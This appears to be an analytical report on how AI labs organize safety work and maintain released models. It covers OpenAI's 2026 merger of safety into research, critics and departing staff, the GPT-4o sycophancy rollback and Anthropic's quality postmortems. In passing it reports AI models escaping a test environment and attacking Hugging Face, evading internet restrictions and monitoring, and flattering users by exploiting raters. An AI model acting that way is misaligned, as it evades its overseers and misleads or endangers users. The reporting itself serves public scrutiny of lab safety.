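| Preparedness, July 2026 (disputed) | Recurring tests and design of safeguards | Not disclosed | Separate leads cover cyber, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement | "Streamlining", according to press reports; OpenAI denies closing the team | Yes |

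Other technology companies had made similar changes before OpenAI. According to press reports at the time, Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in March 2023 as part of 10,000 job cuts, but kept its Office of Responsible AI. The office set the rules, while the team had done the more repetitive work of helping product designers apply them. In November 2023 Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to its generative AI products. OpenAI's changes look more like Meta's, because most of the staff kept their jobs and moved closer to the people who build the models.

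### The case for merging

A separate safety team tends to get a model late. Meyer reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI's staff had nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch in 2024. Suppose a lab trains a model for twelve weeks and hands it to a separate team two weeks before launch. If the team finds a week later that the model gives useful help with breaking into computer networks, there is no time to retrain it, so the team has to demand a delay or put a filter in front of the model. A safety researcher working with the training group could test a checkpoint, a saved intermediate version, in week four. The group could then change the training data for the remaining eight weeks, and no one would have to argue for a delay.

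Some safety properties also depend on how a lab trains the model, and a test at the end can only reveal that they are missing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) gives the example of monitorability, meaning how reliably a monitor can spot mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to catch than one that doesn't. The people who choose the training methods can accidentally damage this property, so a safety researcher needs to be present when they choose. OpenAI now evaluates monitorability during training as well as before release.

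Chen's point about speed is also good. If two departments need two weeks to hand a model over, the handover takes up a thirteenth of a six-month release cycle but a third of a six-week one.

Several AI safety experts told The Information in 2024 that keeping the Superalignment team apart from the rest of research may have been a problem from the start, partly because separation can set the two groups against each other. The team also had to ask other executives for chips. Glaese is in charge of both training and safety, so in principle she can move researchers or chips from training to safety without asking a rival department. Safety staff in a research group may also get more of the credit and promotions that go to people who build models, which would help with the esteem problem, if not the money.

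OpenAI also generally merges specialists into larger groups. In November 2026 it moved its robotics researchers into Chen's main research group and its hardware specialists into the Applied division, according to Sostav's *OpenAI реорганизовала подразделение робототехники и перевела сотрудников в другие отделы*, which cites Fortune. It had also shut its Sora video app. Robotics and video generation are new work, so OpenAI seems to be putting its main product ahead of all other work, including new projects.

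### The case against

Constantin objects that under the new arrangement "no single team now holds the whole picture". Suppose a model is fairly good at hacking and at improving its own tools, and the leads for cyber and self-improvement each correctly find it just inside their limit. The model may still be too dangerous to release, because the two abilities combined let it do things that neither lead tested for. Somebody therefore has to review both results together.

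At OpenAI that person is presumably Jain, which weakens the objection. But one executive with many other duties is a poor substitute for a team unless she has staff whose job is to combine the results. OpenAI's three subjects (cyber, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement) also don't clearly cover containing a model, and the models that attacked Hugging Face had broken out of a test environment. Containment may belong to Glaese's alignment staff, but OpenAI's statement did not mention it.

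Critics can also argue that a shared budget hides cuts. When a company cuts a separate team's budget, the team's leader notices and can complain. If safety and research share a budget, a manager can move three engineers from testing to a delayed training run without any record of a cut. Recurring work is especially vulnerable to such cuts because skipping one round of checks seldom has immediate consequences. OpenAI has not said whether the safety teams under Glaese have their own budget, and its 20 percent compute pledge now covers the whole company, so it would not reveal a cut to those teams. Even when a team notices a shortage, it may not be able to fix it, as the Superalignment team found.

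The most serious objection is to the reporting line. The safety teams report to Glaese, who reports to Chen, according to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* by the newsletter writer aidatumpoint. Chen's job is to deliver better models, so a safety reviewer who wants to hold one back now has to persuade people whose own success depends on releasing it. Even honest people who have spent months on a model will tend to accept the reassuring interpretation when test results are ambiguous, as they often are.

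A separate safety team is still not fully independent, because all reporting lines in a company eventually meet. In 2024 The Information raised concerns that OpenAI's structure after Superalignment concentrated power under Altman, who at first also sat on the board committee meant to advise on safety. Separation moves disputes between the heads of safety and research up to the chief executive, who hears both opinions. If both functions report to one vice president, the chief executive may receive a single recommendation or never hear about the dispute.

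OpenAI also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release, according to its November post. The Safety Advisory Group (an internal panel) and the board's Safety and Security Committee provide further oversight. But the post says only that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. If that review is optional, the people inside the research organization can decide when to ask for a second opinion.

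In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's main technical contact with METR, an outside organization that tests AI models and had investigated the Hugging Face attack. Korbak wrote that the head of safety told him he was no longer trusted, and that the only reason he was given was the way he had communicated with METR (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). OpenAI's "research leaders" responded in a note that the three had broken rules on sensitive information and that their safety concerns had played no part in the dismissals (reproduced in Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*).

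Neither side has published enough to settle who is right, and a separate safety department might have dismissed them too. But the case shows that research leaders have authority over safety staff after the merger. Those leaders defended removing a man whose work included helping outsiders examine a failure of the company's own models. The three sent their protest to the board members and oversight bodies, which are outside the research chain of command.

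### What would tell the two apart

The arguments for merging safety teams into research are mostly about the people who build safeguards, while the arguments against it are mostly about the people who judge whether those safeguards are good enough. Heidecke's group did both jobs, and the July reorganization moved both under research. A lab could instead put the builders in the training group and have the evaluators report to someone who isn't responsible for the launch date. The evaluators would then know the models less well, so they would need a right to see checkpoints early.

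Some ordinary records would go a long way towards showing whether OpenAI's version works. If merging helps, the records should show that safety staff get models earlier than they did before July 2026, have more than nine days to test them, and sometimes find things that change how a model is trained. If the critics are right, the records should show that the hours and chips spent on testing each release are falling as releases speed up, and that Glaese or Chen sometimes overruled a reviewer without the advisory group ever hearing about it.

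There is some evidence that the merged organization can stop or delay work for safety reasons. OpenAI says it has paused internal training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to meet its safety standards. Those decisions were expensive, but they followed a public failure that had made caution much easier to justify inside the company. They don't show whether the organization would do the same without a recent failure and with a competitor about to launch. A delay over a risk unknown outside the company would be better evidence.

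On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four organizations that study AI models. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will put six people inside OpenAI for four months to test claims, including one that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

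These assessments mainly cover the models rather than the people, who are the subject of the dispute over merging. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangement, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. For now, an assessor could find that a model's safeguards are weak but be unable to learn whether a reviewer had warned about them and been overruled.

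## What departing staff say, and how far it counts as evidence

Outside assessors can learn little about how OpenAI's staff work, so much of what the public knows comes from people who have quit or been fired. Few of these departures concern upkeep, though reporters tend to present them all as warnings about safety. The most useful account comes from David Robinson, whose job at OpenAI was close to upkeep and who explained his resignation in The Atlantic on October 3, 2026.

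### Writing the launch safety reports

Robinson led the writing of the launch safety reports, or system cards, that OpenAI publishes with its major models. He trained as a lawyer and is not a programmer. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* describes him as a go-between for the teams that build the models, who mostly aren't writers, and outsiders who want to know what a model does, how it works and what could go wrong. He also led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework, which sets out how OpenAI tracks and protects against catastrophic risks.

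Suppose the lab that made Wren is about to release its successor. The report writer needs test results from the teams that cover fraud, hacking and biological weapons, a description of each safeguard from the engineers who built it, and an explanation for any result that got worse. Wren's report helps only with the layout, because its figures describe the old model. If researchers retrain the successor ten days before launch to fix a fault, someone has to work out which tests to rerun. The report is due on launch day and the writer can't finish it until the tests end, so any delay in testing leaves the writer less time.

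A lab has to do all this for every major launch. Robinson's job let him see the weeks before a release closely, since he depended on every testing team for material. He had less reason to see the work that follows a release, when reviewers sort alarms and engineers fix faults at night, so his testimony about it is weaker.

### Robinson's argument

Robinson wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). The company calls this iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in steps and improving the safeguards in response to problems. Robinson described a culture of "extreme confidence" and "perpetual sprints", and argued that the method "guarantees periodic failures" (Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*).

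In an NPR interview carried by WBOI, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), Robinson said the method had worked well for chatbots but no longer suits agents, which are models that take actions in the world. He wants labs to run more like airports or nuclear plants, with enough redundancy that one mistake can't cause a disaster. He gave the example of an aircraft mechanic who has slept badly and ticks the wrong box, but whose error is caught by someone or something else.

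Robinson also wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with experience of making aircraft fly safely, running reactors without a meltdown or helping the financial system grow without collapsing (quoted by thezvi in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*). He could have missed a few such people in a company of thousands. But he drafted OpenAI's rules on catastrophic risk, and it would be odd if the company employed experts in preventing catastrophes and none of them had helped with the rules.

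His examples of failure fit his argument less well. They include the attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of agents and a model that got around restrictions on its internet access. Both happened during testing or training, not after a public release. They are better evidence that OpenAI took the same approach to its own containment, running the system first and strengthening the barriers after something got through.

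His call for redundancy is about upkeep, but he also calls for new science, which is safety research. He told the podcaster Ezra Klein that alignment is a science problem, and that labs are not short of resources or effort but "don't know how" to solve it. More inspectors wouldn't help with that. He told NPR that he worries most about loss of control, in which a system pursues its own agenda and people struggle to shut it down.

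OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down" (The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*). It also pointed to wider work with outside evaluators and to real-time monitoring meant to catch bad behaviour earlier in training, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. OpenAI has paused training and held a model back, so the reply has some force, but it doesn't address the sprints or the missing expertise. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reports that in September an OpenAI representative had linked the incidents to a lack of measures for detecting misalignment and to models advancing faster than expected, which concedes part of Robinson's case.

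### If repairs keep the public safe, repair staff are safety staff

The essay prompted an argument about iterative deployment, which thezvi also reproduces. Miles Brundage, the former head of AGI Readiness, said he regretted helping to spread the term. He still thinks labs should learn from experience what they can't learn any other way, but he objects to releasing a product with known flaws, which "just speeds up shipping". An OpenAI employee who posts as roon called the method a massive success. He argued that if models have become too dangerous to scale much further, the company will have learned that through iterative deployment.

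The approach roon describes requires staff. A lab learns from a release only if somebody collects the complaints, works out the cause and fixes it, and users carry the risk until then. A lab that justifies early release this way has made its repair team part of its safety system, so it should worry about a shortage of repair staff as much as about a failed safeguard.

Faster releases can create that shortage even if the repair team's budget and headcount stay the same. Suppose each new model has 100 serious faults, testing catches 70, and the other 30 turn up in use. A team that fixes ten a month keeps up if the lab releases a model every three months. If the lab releases one every six weeks, 20 faults arrive each month and 60 are still open after half a year. If testing also gets shorter and catches only 50 of the 100, the backlog after half a year is 140. AI tools may speed up repairs,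 and a new model may remove old faults, so the lab would have to measure its backlog to know whether the team is keeping up.

The workload is large. Asianet Newsable says that OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models tried to get past guardrails, escape test environments or avoid monitoring. Investigating 20,000 of them at one person-hour each would occupy about eleven people for a year. Software can presumably dismiss many of them, but people still have to check the software.

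Repair is also more limited for agents, because a lab can withdraw and correct a bad answer about drug doses but can't undo an agent's break-in at another company. As models act more on their own, some of the work has to move from repair to prevention. People at Robinson's airport repeat the same inspections every day whether or not anything is wrong, so his proposal would give labs much more upkeep to do.

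Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate*, which relays Business Insider, reports that the departing OpenAI leader could have stayed to fight for major changes to staffing and culture, but he and his colleagues were always absorbed in current projects. This looks like a capability trap, where a team is too busy to do the work that would make it less busy. But the published accounts of his essay and interviews include no staffing figures and no example of managers refusing a request for help. The Superalignment researchers described specific refusals, so their evidence of a shortage is stronger than his, although they weren't doing upkeep.

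### Days instead of months

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test new models, down from months. Testers had six months with GPT-4, while some had less than a week with a model due for release that month. OpenAI's staff reportedly had nine days to test GPT-4o in 2024, which fits the same trend.

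OpenAI told the paper that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. That is a reasonable explanation for some tests, since a program can ask a model thousands of biology questions overnight, but not for hands-on probing, where a specialist tries one approach, thinks about the result and tries another. One person who tested GPT-4 told the paper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing, so a tester with a week would presumably have missed them.

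The team responsible for these tests also kept changing leaders. OpenAI set up Preparedness in December 2023 under Aleksander Mądry, then reassigned him and gave the job to Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who stepped down in 2025 (Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*). Dylan Scandinaro, who arrived in February 2026, was at least its third head in just over two years.

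OpenAI has since moved some testing earlier. Under the agreements of November 2026, thezvi reports, outside assessors can get model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems as their work requires. The first assessments focus on models in training and internal use, and Apollo's team has four months. This is an improvement on a few days of testing at the end, but it is a pilot and doesn't guarantee a minimum testing time for each launch. Nobody outside OpenAI seems to have comparable figures for the releases of 2026. A launch safety report could supply them by giving the dates when testers received the final model and when it went on sale.

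### Departures over other disputes

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned on February 9, 2026. His resignation letter warned that "the world is in peril". He gave no specific reason for leaving, but wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" (Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*). Although his team's name suggests upkeep, it did research, and the quoted passages don't mention staff, compute or time. He made no accusation specific enough for Anthropic to confirm or deny.

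That week Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plan to put advertising in ChatGPT, and news broke that the company had fired a safety executive, Ryan Beiermeister, for sex discrimination, a charge she calls false. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) grouped Sharma with others who left AI companies that week and described a pattern of people responsible for safety leaving over ethical concerns. The evidence for that pattern is weak, because the advertising dispute was about how to make money from a product and Sharma's reasons are unclear.

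In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Kommersant reports that the company accused them of passing confidential information to an AI safety organization. This may refer to the messages to METR that Korbak says he was fired for, in which case he and OpenAI disagree only about whether he was allowed to send them. The case concerns what employees may tell outsiders, and it affects upkeep only indirectly. Outside testers depend on someone inside the company to answer their questions, and OpenAI now has to find another person to do that.

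A person's job is also a poor guide to their complaint. Steven Adler had led safety work on product launches at OpenAI, which was close to Robinson's work, but when he spoke out in January 2025 he criticized the race to build AGI (Fortune (2025)). Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic in September 2026, had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a new model, and also objected to the race. Leike resigned in 2024 mainly over resources for research on future models. Of these departing staff, only Robinson complained substantially about upkeep, and his complaint was partly about something else.

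### What kind of witnesses leavers are

The best argument for taking departures seriously is that the leavers give up a lot. Lawfare made this argument in 2024 about Leike, Daniel Kokotajlo and Cullen O'Keefe. OpenAI was arguably the best place in the world for a researcher worried about AI to work, with the strongest models to study and a good position from which to raise the alarm. Someone who gives that up has probably lost confidence in the company.

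But people don't always resign because they disapprove of their employer. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage, who wanted to work from outside, still advised most people to take a job at OpenAI if they could. Others go to a competitor. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks to do similar research, while Scandinaro moved from Anthropic to OpenAI. A move like that shows where someone expects to work better, but it also gives them a reason to think badly of their old employer.

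People who leave are not a representative sample of those who worked there. The unhappiest go first, and only some of them write essays. Playtech reports that Robinson hired a public relations firm to handle the attention. Press coverage added to it, and Kommersant's headline wrongly called him the head of OpenAI's safety department. The people who stay are quieter partly because they are content, but also because of money and fear, and the October dismissals won't have encouraged them to speak. Even OpenAI's new assessors have limited freedom to pass on what staff tell them. Apollo can publish information from employee discussions only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

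Robinson is a more credible source than most. Talking Points Memo notes that he came from neither Silicon Valley nor the circle long preoccupied with AI catastrophe, although he may have absorbed the company's assumptions during his three years there. Joshua Achiam, who overlapped with him at OpenAI, called him sober and thoughtful and described the core of his critique as "substantial and correct". Robinson also described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices, which someone with a grudge usually wouldn't do.

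The views of people who stayed are scarcer but don't have the same bias. Infobae's *OpenAI seguía entrenando modelos de IA peligrosos pese a sus propias advertencias* (2026) reports that in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI employees signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the government for regulation to slow AI development. So people who left weren't the only ones worried about speed. On upkeep, the most relevant testimony comes from Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left in 2025 without a complaint about safety. His essay *Reflections on OpenAI* says that many people worked on safety systems, and that he saw more attention to practical risks such as abuse, self-harm and attempts to hijack a model than to theoretical ones. If he is right, OpenAI neglected research on future dangers more than the daily work of protecting users. But he was an engineer describing other people's teams,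 and he left more than a year before Robinson.

### Half of OpenAI's AGI-safety staff

Kokotajlo's estimate that OpenAI's AGI-safety staff fell from about 30 to about 16 implies about fourteen departures, or 47 percent. That figure means little without knowing how many people would have left anyway.

OpenAI doesn't publish its turnover, but French-Owen's account allows a crude estimate. The company grew from 1,000 to 3,000 people during his stay of just over a year, and at the end he was in the top 30 percent by tenure (Willison). If all 1,000 earlier employees had stayed, he would have been at about 33 percent. At 30 percent, about 900 of them remained, so about a tenth had left. Because these are round numbers, the true figure could be anywhere from almost nothing to a fifth.

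With turnover of 10% a year, a group of 30 would take about six years to shrink to 16. At three times that rate, it would take nearly two. Kokotajlo doesn't give exact dates for his estimate, but at least seven of OpenAI's safety researchers left in the six months to mid-May 2024, when one or two would have left a group of 30 with ordinary turnover. If his numbers are roughly right, this group shrank unusually fast.

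The fourteen departures are weaker evidence that OpenAI was unsafe than fourteen separate decisions would be, because they had a few shared causes. The board crisis, Sutskever's absence and the closure of the Superalignment team affected many of the fourteen at once, and people whose team has closed may leave for that reason alone. OpenAI had also dismissed two of the seven over an alleged leak.

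The choice of group matters even more. If we add 100 of the people who worked on ChatGPT's behaviour to the 30, the same fourteen departures are 11 percent of 130, close to the estimate of ordinary turnover. Some of the 100 must have left too, so 11 percent is a minimum, but it is far below half.

People outside safety also left in 2026. Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* names ten other senior people who left OpenAI that year. Three had worked on safety, ethics or the company's mission. The rest included the chief operating officer, the chief revenue officer, the chief marketing officer and the head of robotics. These names don't give a departure rate, because nobody counts the people who stayed. No former employee seems to have offered even a rough count like Kokotajlo's for the staff who write launch reports, review flagged conversations and rerun tests.

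## Repairing a released model: the GPT-4o sycophancy update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, found within days that the new version flattered its users, and withdrew it. Outsiders know more about this repair than about almost any other at an AI lab. OpenAI published two accounts of it within about a week. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) added staff accounts from the New York Times' interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

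Sycophancy in an AI model means seeking people's approval at the expense of accuracy or their real interests. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* notes that such a model may learn to exploit quirks in the people who rate it instead of giving better answers. When one user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI also admitted to more serious effects, such as fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

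### What OpenAI changed

GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT since May 2024, and OpenAI had given it five major updates, mostly to its personality and helpfulness. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each update repeats the later stages of training. Engineers first train the model on examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning to push it towards answers that score highly on a set of reward signals. These signals cover things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour.

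The April update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a hopeless business plan, and the model can either answer honestly or flatter him. The primary signal scores the honest answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5, so honesty leads by 0.3. Users' ratings favour flattery by 0.9 to 0.3. If engineers add the ratings at a weight of 0.4, flattery gains 0.24 and honesty still leads by 0.06. If they leave the ratings out but cut the weight of the primary signal to three quarters, honesty leads by 0.225. If they do both, flattery leads by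 0.015 and training starts to favour it. An engineer who tested each change separately would have approved both, because honesty still led each time.

### How the testers lost to the usage figures

OpenAI ran automated tests of the new model's maths, coding and conversation. It also ran safety tests that could block a launch, but these mostly covered harm done by malicious users, whereas flattery mostly harms users who mean well. Experienced model designers then talked to the model at length, which staff called a "vibe check". Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving a small group of users the new version and comparing their behaviour with everyone else's.

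The automated tests generally looked good. Four employees told the Times that in the A/B test, users preferred the answers of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. This result was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI had just trained the model partly on thumbs ratings, and a model trained to please users will tend to do well on a test that measures thumbs ratings, preferences and usage.

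Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, ran the vibe check, and its members thought HH was off. Accounts differ on how clearly they said so. OpenAI wrote that testers had felt the model was "slightly off" but that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. Three employees told the Times that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the channel was about GPT-4o in general, since OpenAI says it had discussed the risk for a while. If the testers did name sycophancy, OpenAI overruled a specific warning rather than a general sense that something was off.

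OpenAI acknowledges that it was wrong to follow the figures over its testers. The figures had more standing within the company. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had come from Dropbox and Instacart, and in early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used the chatbot. He recalled that researchers found this controversial at the time. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned had become an important measure of an update, while the testers could offer only their judgement.

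A sycophancy test would also have given OpenAI a number. One simple version shows the model the same business plan many times, sometimes as the user's work and sometimes as a stranger's, and checks whether the model praises it more when it is presented as the user's. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, and OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged the behaviour. OpenAI had researchers studying related problems such as emotional reliance, and work on sycophancy tests had begun, but the release process did not yet include one. Including one is upkeep work, because somebody has to run the test again on every candidate model.

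### The rollback

OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Over the weekend, staff watched early usage and feedback while users complained loudly. Late on Sunday, engineers changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because they had to keep the service stable for some 500 million weekly users. Also on Monday, the ChatGPT teams gathered in an improvised war room to find the cause.

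The rollback was also incomplete. The version OpenAI restored, called GG, dated from late March, and Altman had posted that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. OpenAI chose GG because an older version, though less flattering, would have been worse at maths, science and coding. The extreme flattery lasted about five days, but the milder kind stayed for about three more months, until GPT-5 replaced GG in August. GPT-5 was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking.

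OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called the first account "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good postmortem of a service outage. In the second, OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It would also add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a version early, and announce even small updates. It did not say who would decide to block a launch or how many people would do the extra testing.

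In September 2025 OpenAI reportedly moved the Model Behavior team into a larger training group. This involved the same trade-off as the merger of safety and research in July 2026: the testers could object to a reward signal before anyone trained on it, but they now worked for the group whose update they were judging. In April they had noticed the problem in time but were overruled, and working more closely with the engineers helps with that only if the testers also have authority over the launch. The move also doesn't explain GPT-5's better behaviour, since OpenAI had released that model a month earlier.

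### Faults that took weeks to find

OpenAI could see its mistake within a weekend because users were posting screenshots of it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the servers that run its Claude models, which the company took much longer to find.

The first appeared on August 5, when some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer documents, and the answers got worse. It affected 0.8 percent of requests at first. On August 29 a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers sharply increased that share, which reached 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. About 30 percent of those using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in this period had at least one message misrouted. Users sent to a wrong server once were likely to be sent there again, so some had far more trouble than others.

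On August 25 a second fault began to put Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers. The third fault came from an earlier repair. A model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next token, roughly a word or part of a word, and picking among the most likely. Claude is too large for one chip, so many chips share this calculation, and on Google's TPU chips some worked with more precise numbers than others. The chips could therefore disagree about which token was most likely and drop it. Anthropic's engineers had found this problem in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August they fixed what they thought was the root cause and removed the workaround. This exposed a different bug in a fast method of sorting the tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. They then switched to an exact method that is slightly less efficient.

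Anthropic received complaints from early August but could not at first tell them from the normal variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only late in the month. Its routine tests missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A small test can also miss a fault that affects few answers. Suppose a model normally gets 80 percent of 1,000 questions right. If 0.8 percent of the questions go to a bad server and half of those answers turn from right to wrong, the score drops by 0.4 points, but chance alone moves the score by about 1.3 points from one set of questions to another. Engineers would need about 40,000 questions to reduce that variation to 0.2 points.

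Privacy rules also slowed the search by limiting when engineers may read users' conversations. That is a good reason for a slow repair and doesn't suggest neglect. Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, tools for investigating complaints without reading private conversations, and quality tests that run continuously on the systems customers actually use. The continuous tests are the most useful, because a test that bypasses the traffic system can't detect a fault in it.

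Seven months later Anthropic published a similar account, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), of three changes that had made its programming tool worse. In March it lowered the default amount of reasoning because some users were waiting too long for answers. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's internal tests had shown only slightly worse results on most tasks. A later change meant to save computation had a bug that discarded earlier reasoning in some sessions, and an instruction to be less wordy made the code worse. Anthropic again found the complaints hard to tell from normal variation, and neither its tests nor its staff's use of the tool reproduced the problems at first. According to InfoQ (2026), staff were using different builds from the public, and the tests were too narrow to catch a 3 percent drop in quality. Anthropic now says that more staff will use the public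 version and that it will test each change to the system prompt more broadly and release changes gradually.

The second failure came from different faults than the first, though it looks bad after the promises of 2025. The 2025 bugs were in the servers. In 2026 Anthropic's service for outside developers was unaffected, so the new monitoring may have worked where Anthropic installed it.

| Fault | In service | Approximate length | What a user might notice |
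|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, version HH | April 24–29, 2025 | 5 days | Absurd praise |
| GPT-4o, version GG | Late March to August 2025, except for the days of HH | 4 months | Milder flattery |
| Claude, misrouted requests | August 5 to September 4, 2025 | 30 days | Worse answers, for some users |
| Claude, corrupted output | August 25 to September 2, 2025 | 8 days | Stray foreign characters |
| Claude Code, less reasoning | March 4 to April 7, 2026 | 34 days | Less intelligent answers |
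| Claude Code, lost reasoning | March 26 to April 10, 2026 | 15 days | Worse work in some sessions |
| Claude Code, shorter answers | April 16–20, 2026 | 4 days | Slightly worse code |

The labs mostly fixed blatant faults within days, while vaguer ones lasted weeks or months. The cut in reasoning was an exception, lasting 34 days even though users noticed it quickly. Anthropic had made that change on purpose, so it had to accept that it was a mistake before fixing it. The shortest fault in the table was subtle, but it began while Anthropic was already investigating the others.

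### The "code red" of December 2025

The best evidence against the claim that labs neglect upkeep is a memo that Sam Altman sent to OpenAI's staff on December 1, 2025. Jacobs's *Sam Altman orders "code red" for ChatGPT*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that he declared the highest of the company's three levels of urgency in order to improve ChatGPT. He wanted the chatbot to be faster, more reliable, more personal and able to answer a wider range of questions. OpenAI would delay work on advertising, health and shopping agents, and a personal assistant called Pulse. Altman encouraged temporary transfers to the ChatGPT team and set up a daily call for the people responsible for improving it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) confirmed the main points with its own sources.

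The chief executive put speed and reliability ahead of new projects, whereas innovation-centred thinking would have put new projects first. He even delayed advertising, which might have brought in money.

Competition explains the "code red" memo well, and Goldman (2025) describes it as a response to Google's Gemini 3. OpenAI made no profit and had committed to spending more than $1 trillion on computing, according to Castanet's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman declares 'code red' to improve ChatGPT*, so it could hardly afford to lose users. Employees also told The Information that gains in the model's intelligence no longer seemed to matter to most ChatGPT users. If a smarter model doesn't bring in more users, an executive has a purely commercial reason to spend more on making the existing product work.

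The memo is only a partial counterexample, though. Personalization and a wider range of answers are product improvements, so only part of the effort was upkeep. The delayed projects were also new products, not new models. OpenAI was still due to release a new reasoning model the following week, and nothing in the reports suggests that Altman took chips or researchers away from training. The "code red" therefore shows upkeep taking priority over shopping agents, but not over capability development.

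OpenAI has handled other complaints from paying users quickly. After a troubled product launch in July 2026, its staff spent 24 hours reading feedback and twice in one day reset the usage limits customers were hitting, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits it "didn't get everything quite right" with ChatGPT Work launch*.

Attention from customers doesn't guarantee a reliable service. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) describes an analysis by the network-testing firm Ookla of problems that American users reported with four AI apps. Days of major disruption rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, and Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. The method exaggerates Claude's decline. Ookla counted a day as a disruption when reports exceeded ten times the service's own median for the whole period, and Claude had almost no reports in early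 2025, so growth in its use would have pushed some later days over that threshold. But growth can also outpace upkeep, even when a company has every reason to pay for it. ChatGPT's median number of daily reports was lower in April 2026 than a year earlier, as one would hope after a "code red".

### Faults that customers do not report

Most of these cases fit the view that labs fund upkeep where it protects revenue. If that view is right, labs will neglect faults that customers don't complain about. Sycophancy is a good test because many users like it. They complained about HH because its sycophancy was ridiculous, but a version that agreed with them a little too often got better ratings and more visits, so the fault looked like a success on OpenAI's usual measures.

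Those measures also hid the users most at risk. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07 percent of users, about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In an A/B test with 100,000 users, that would be about 70 people. If some of them started talking to ChatGPT for hours every day, the return rate would rise slightly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. Such cases can't establish how many people would have fallen ill anyway. But OpenAI had no count in the spring of 2025, because its investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and not yet for signs of distress.

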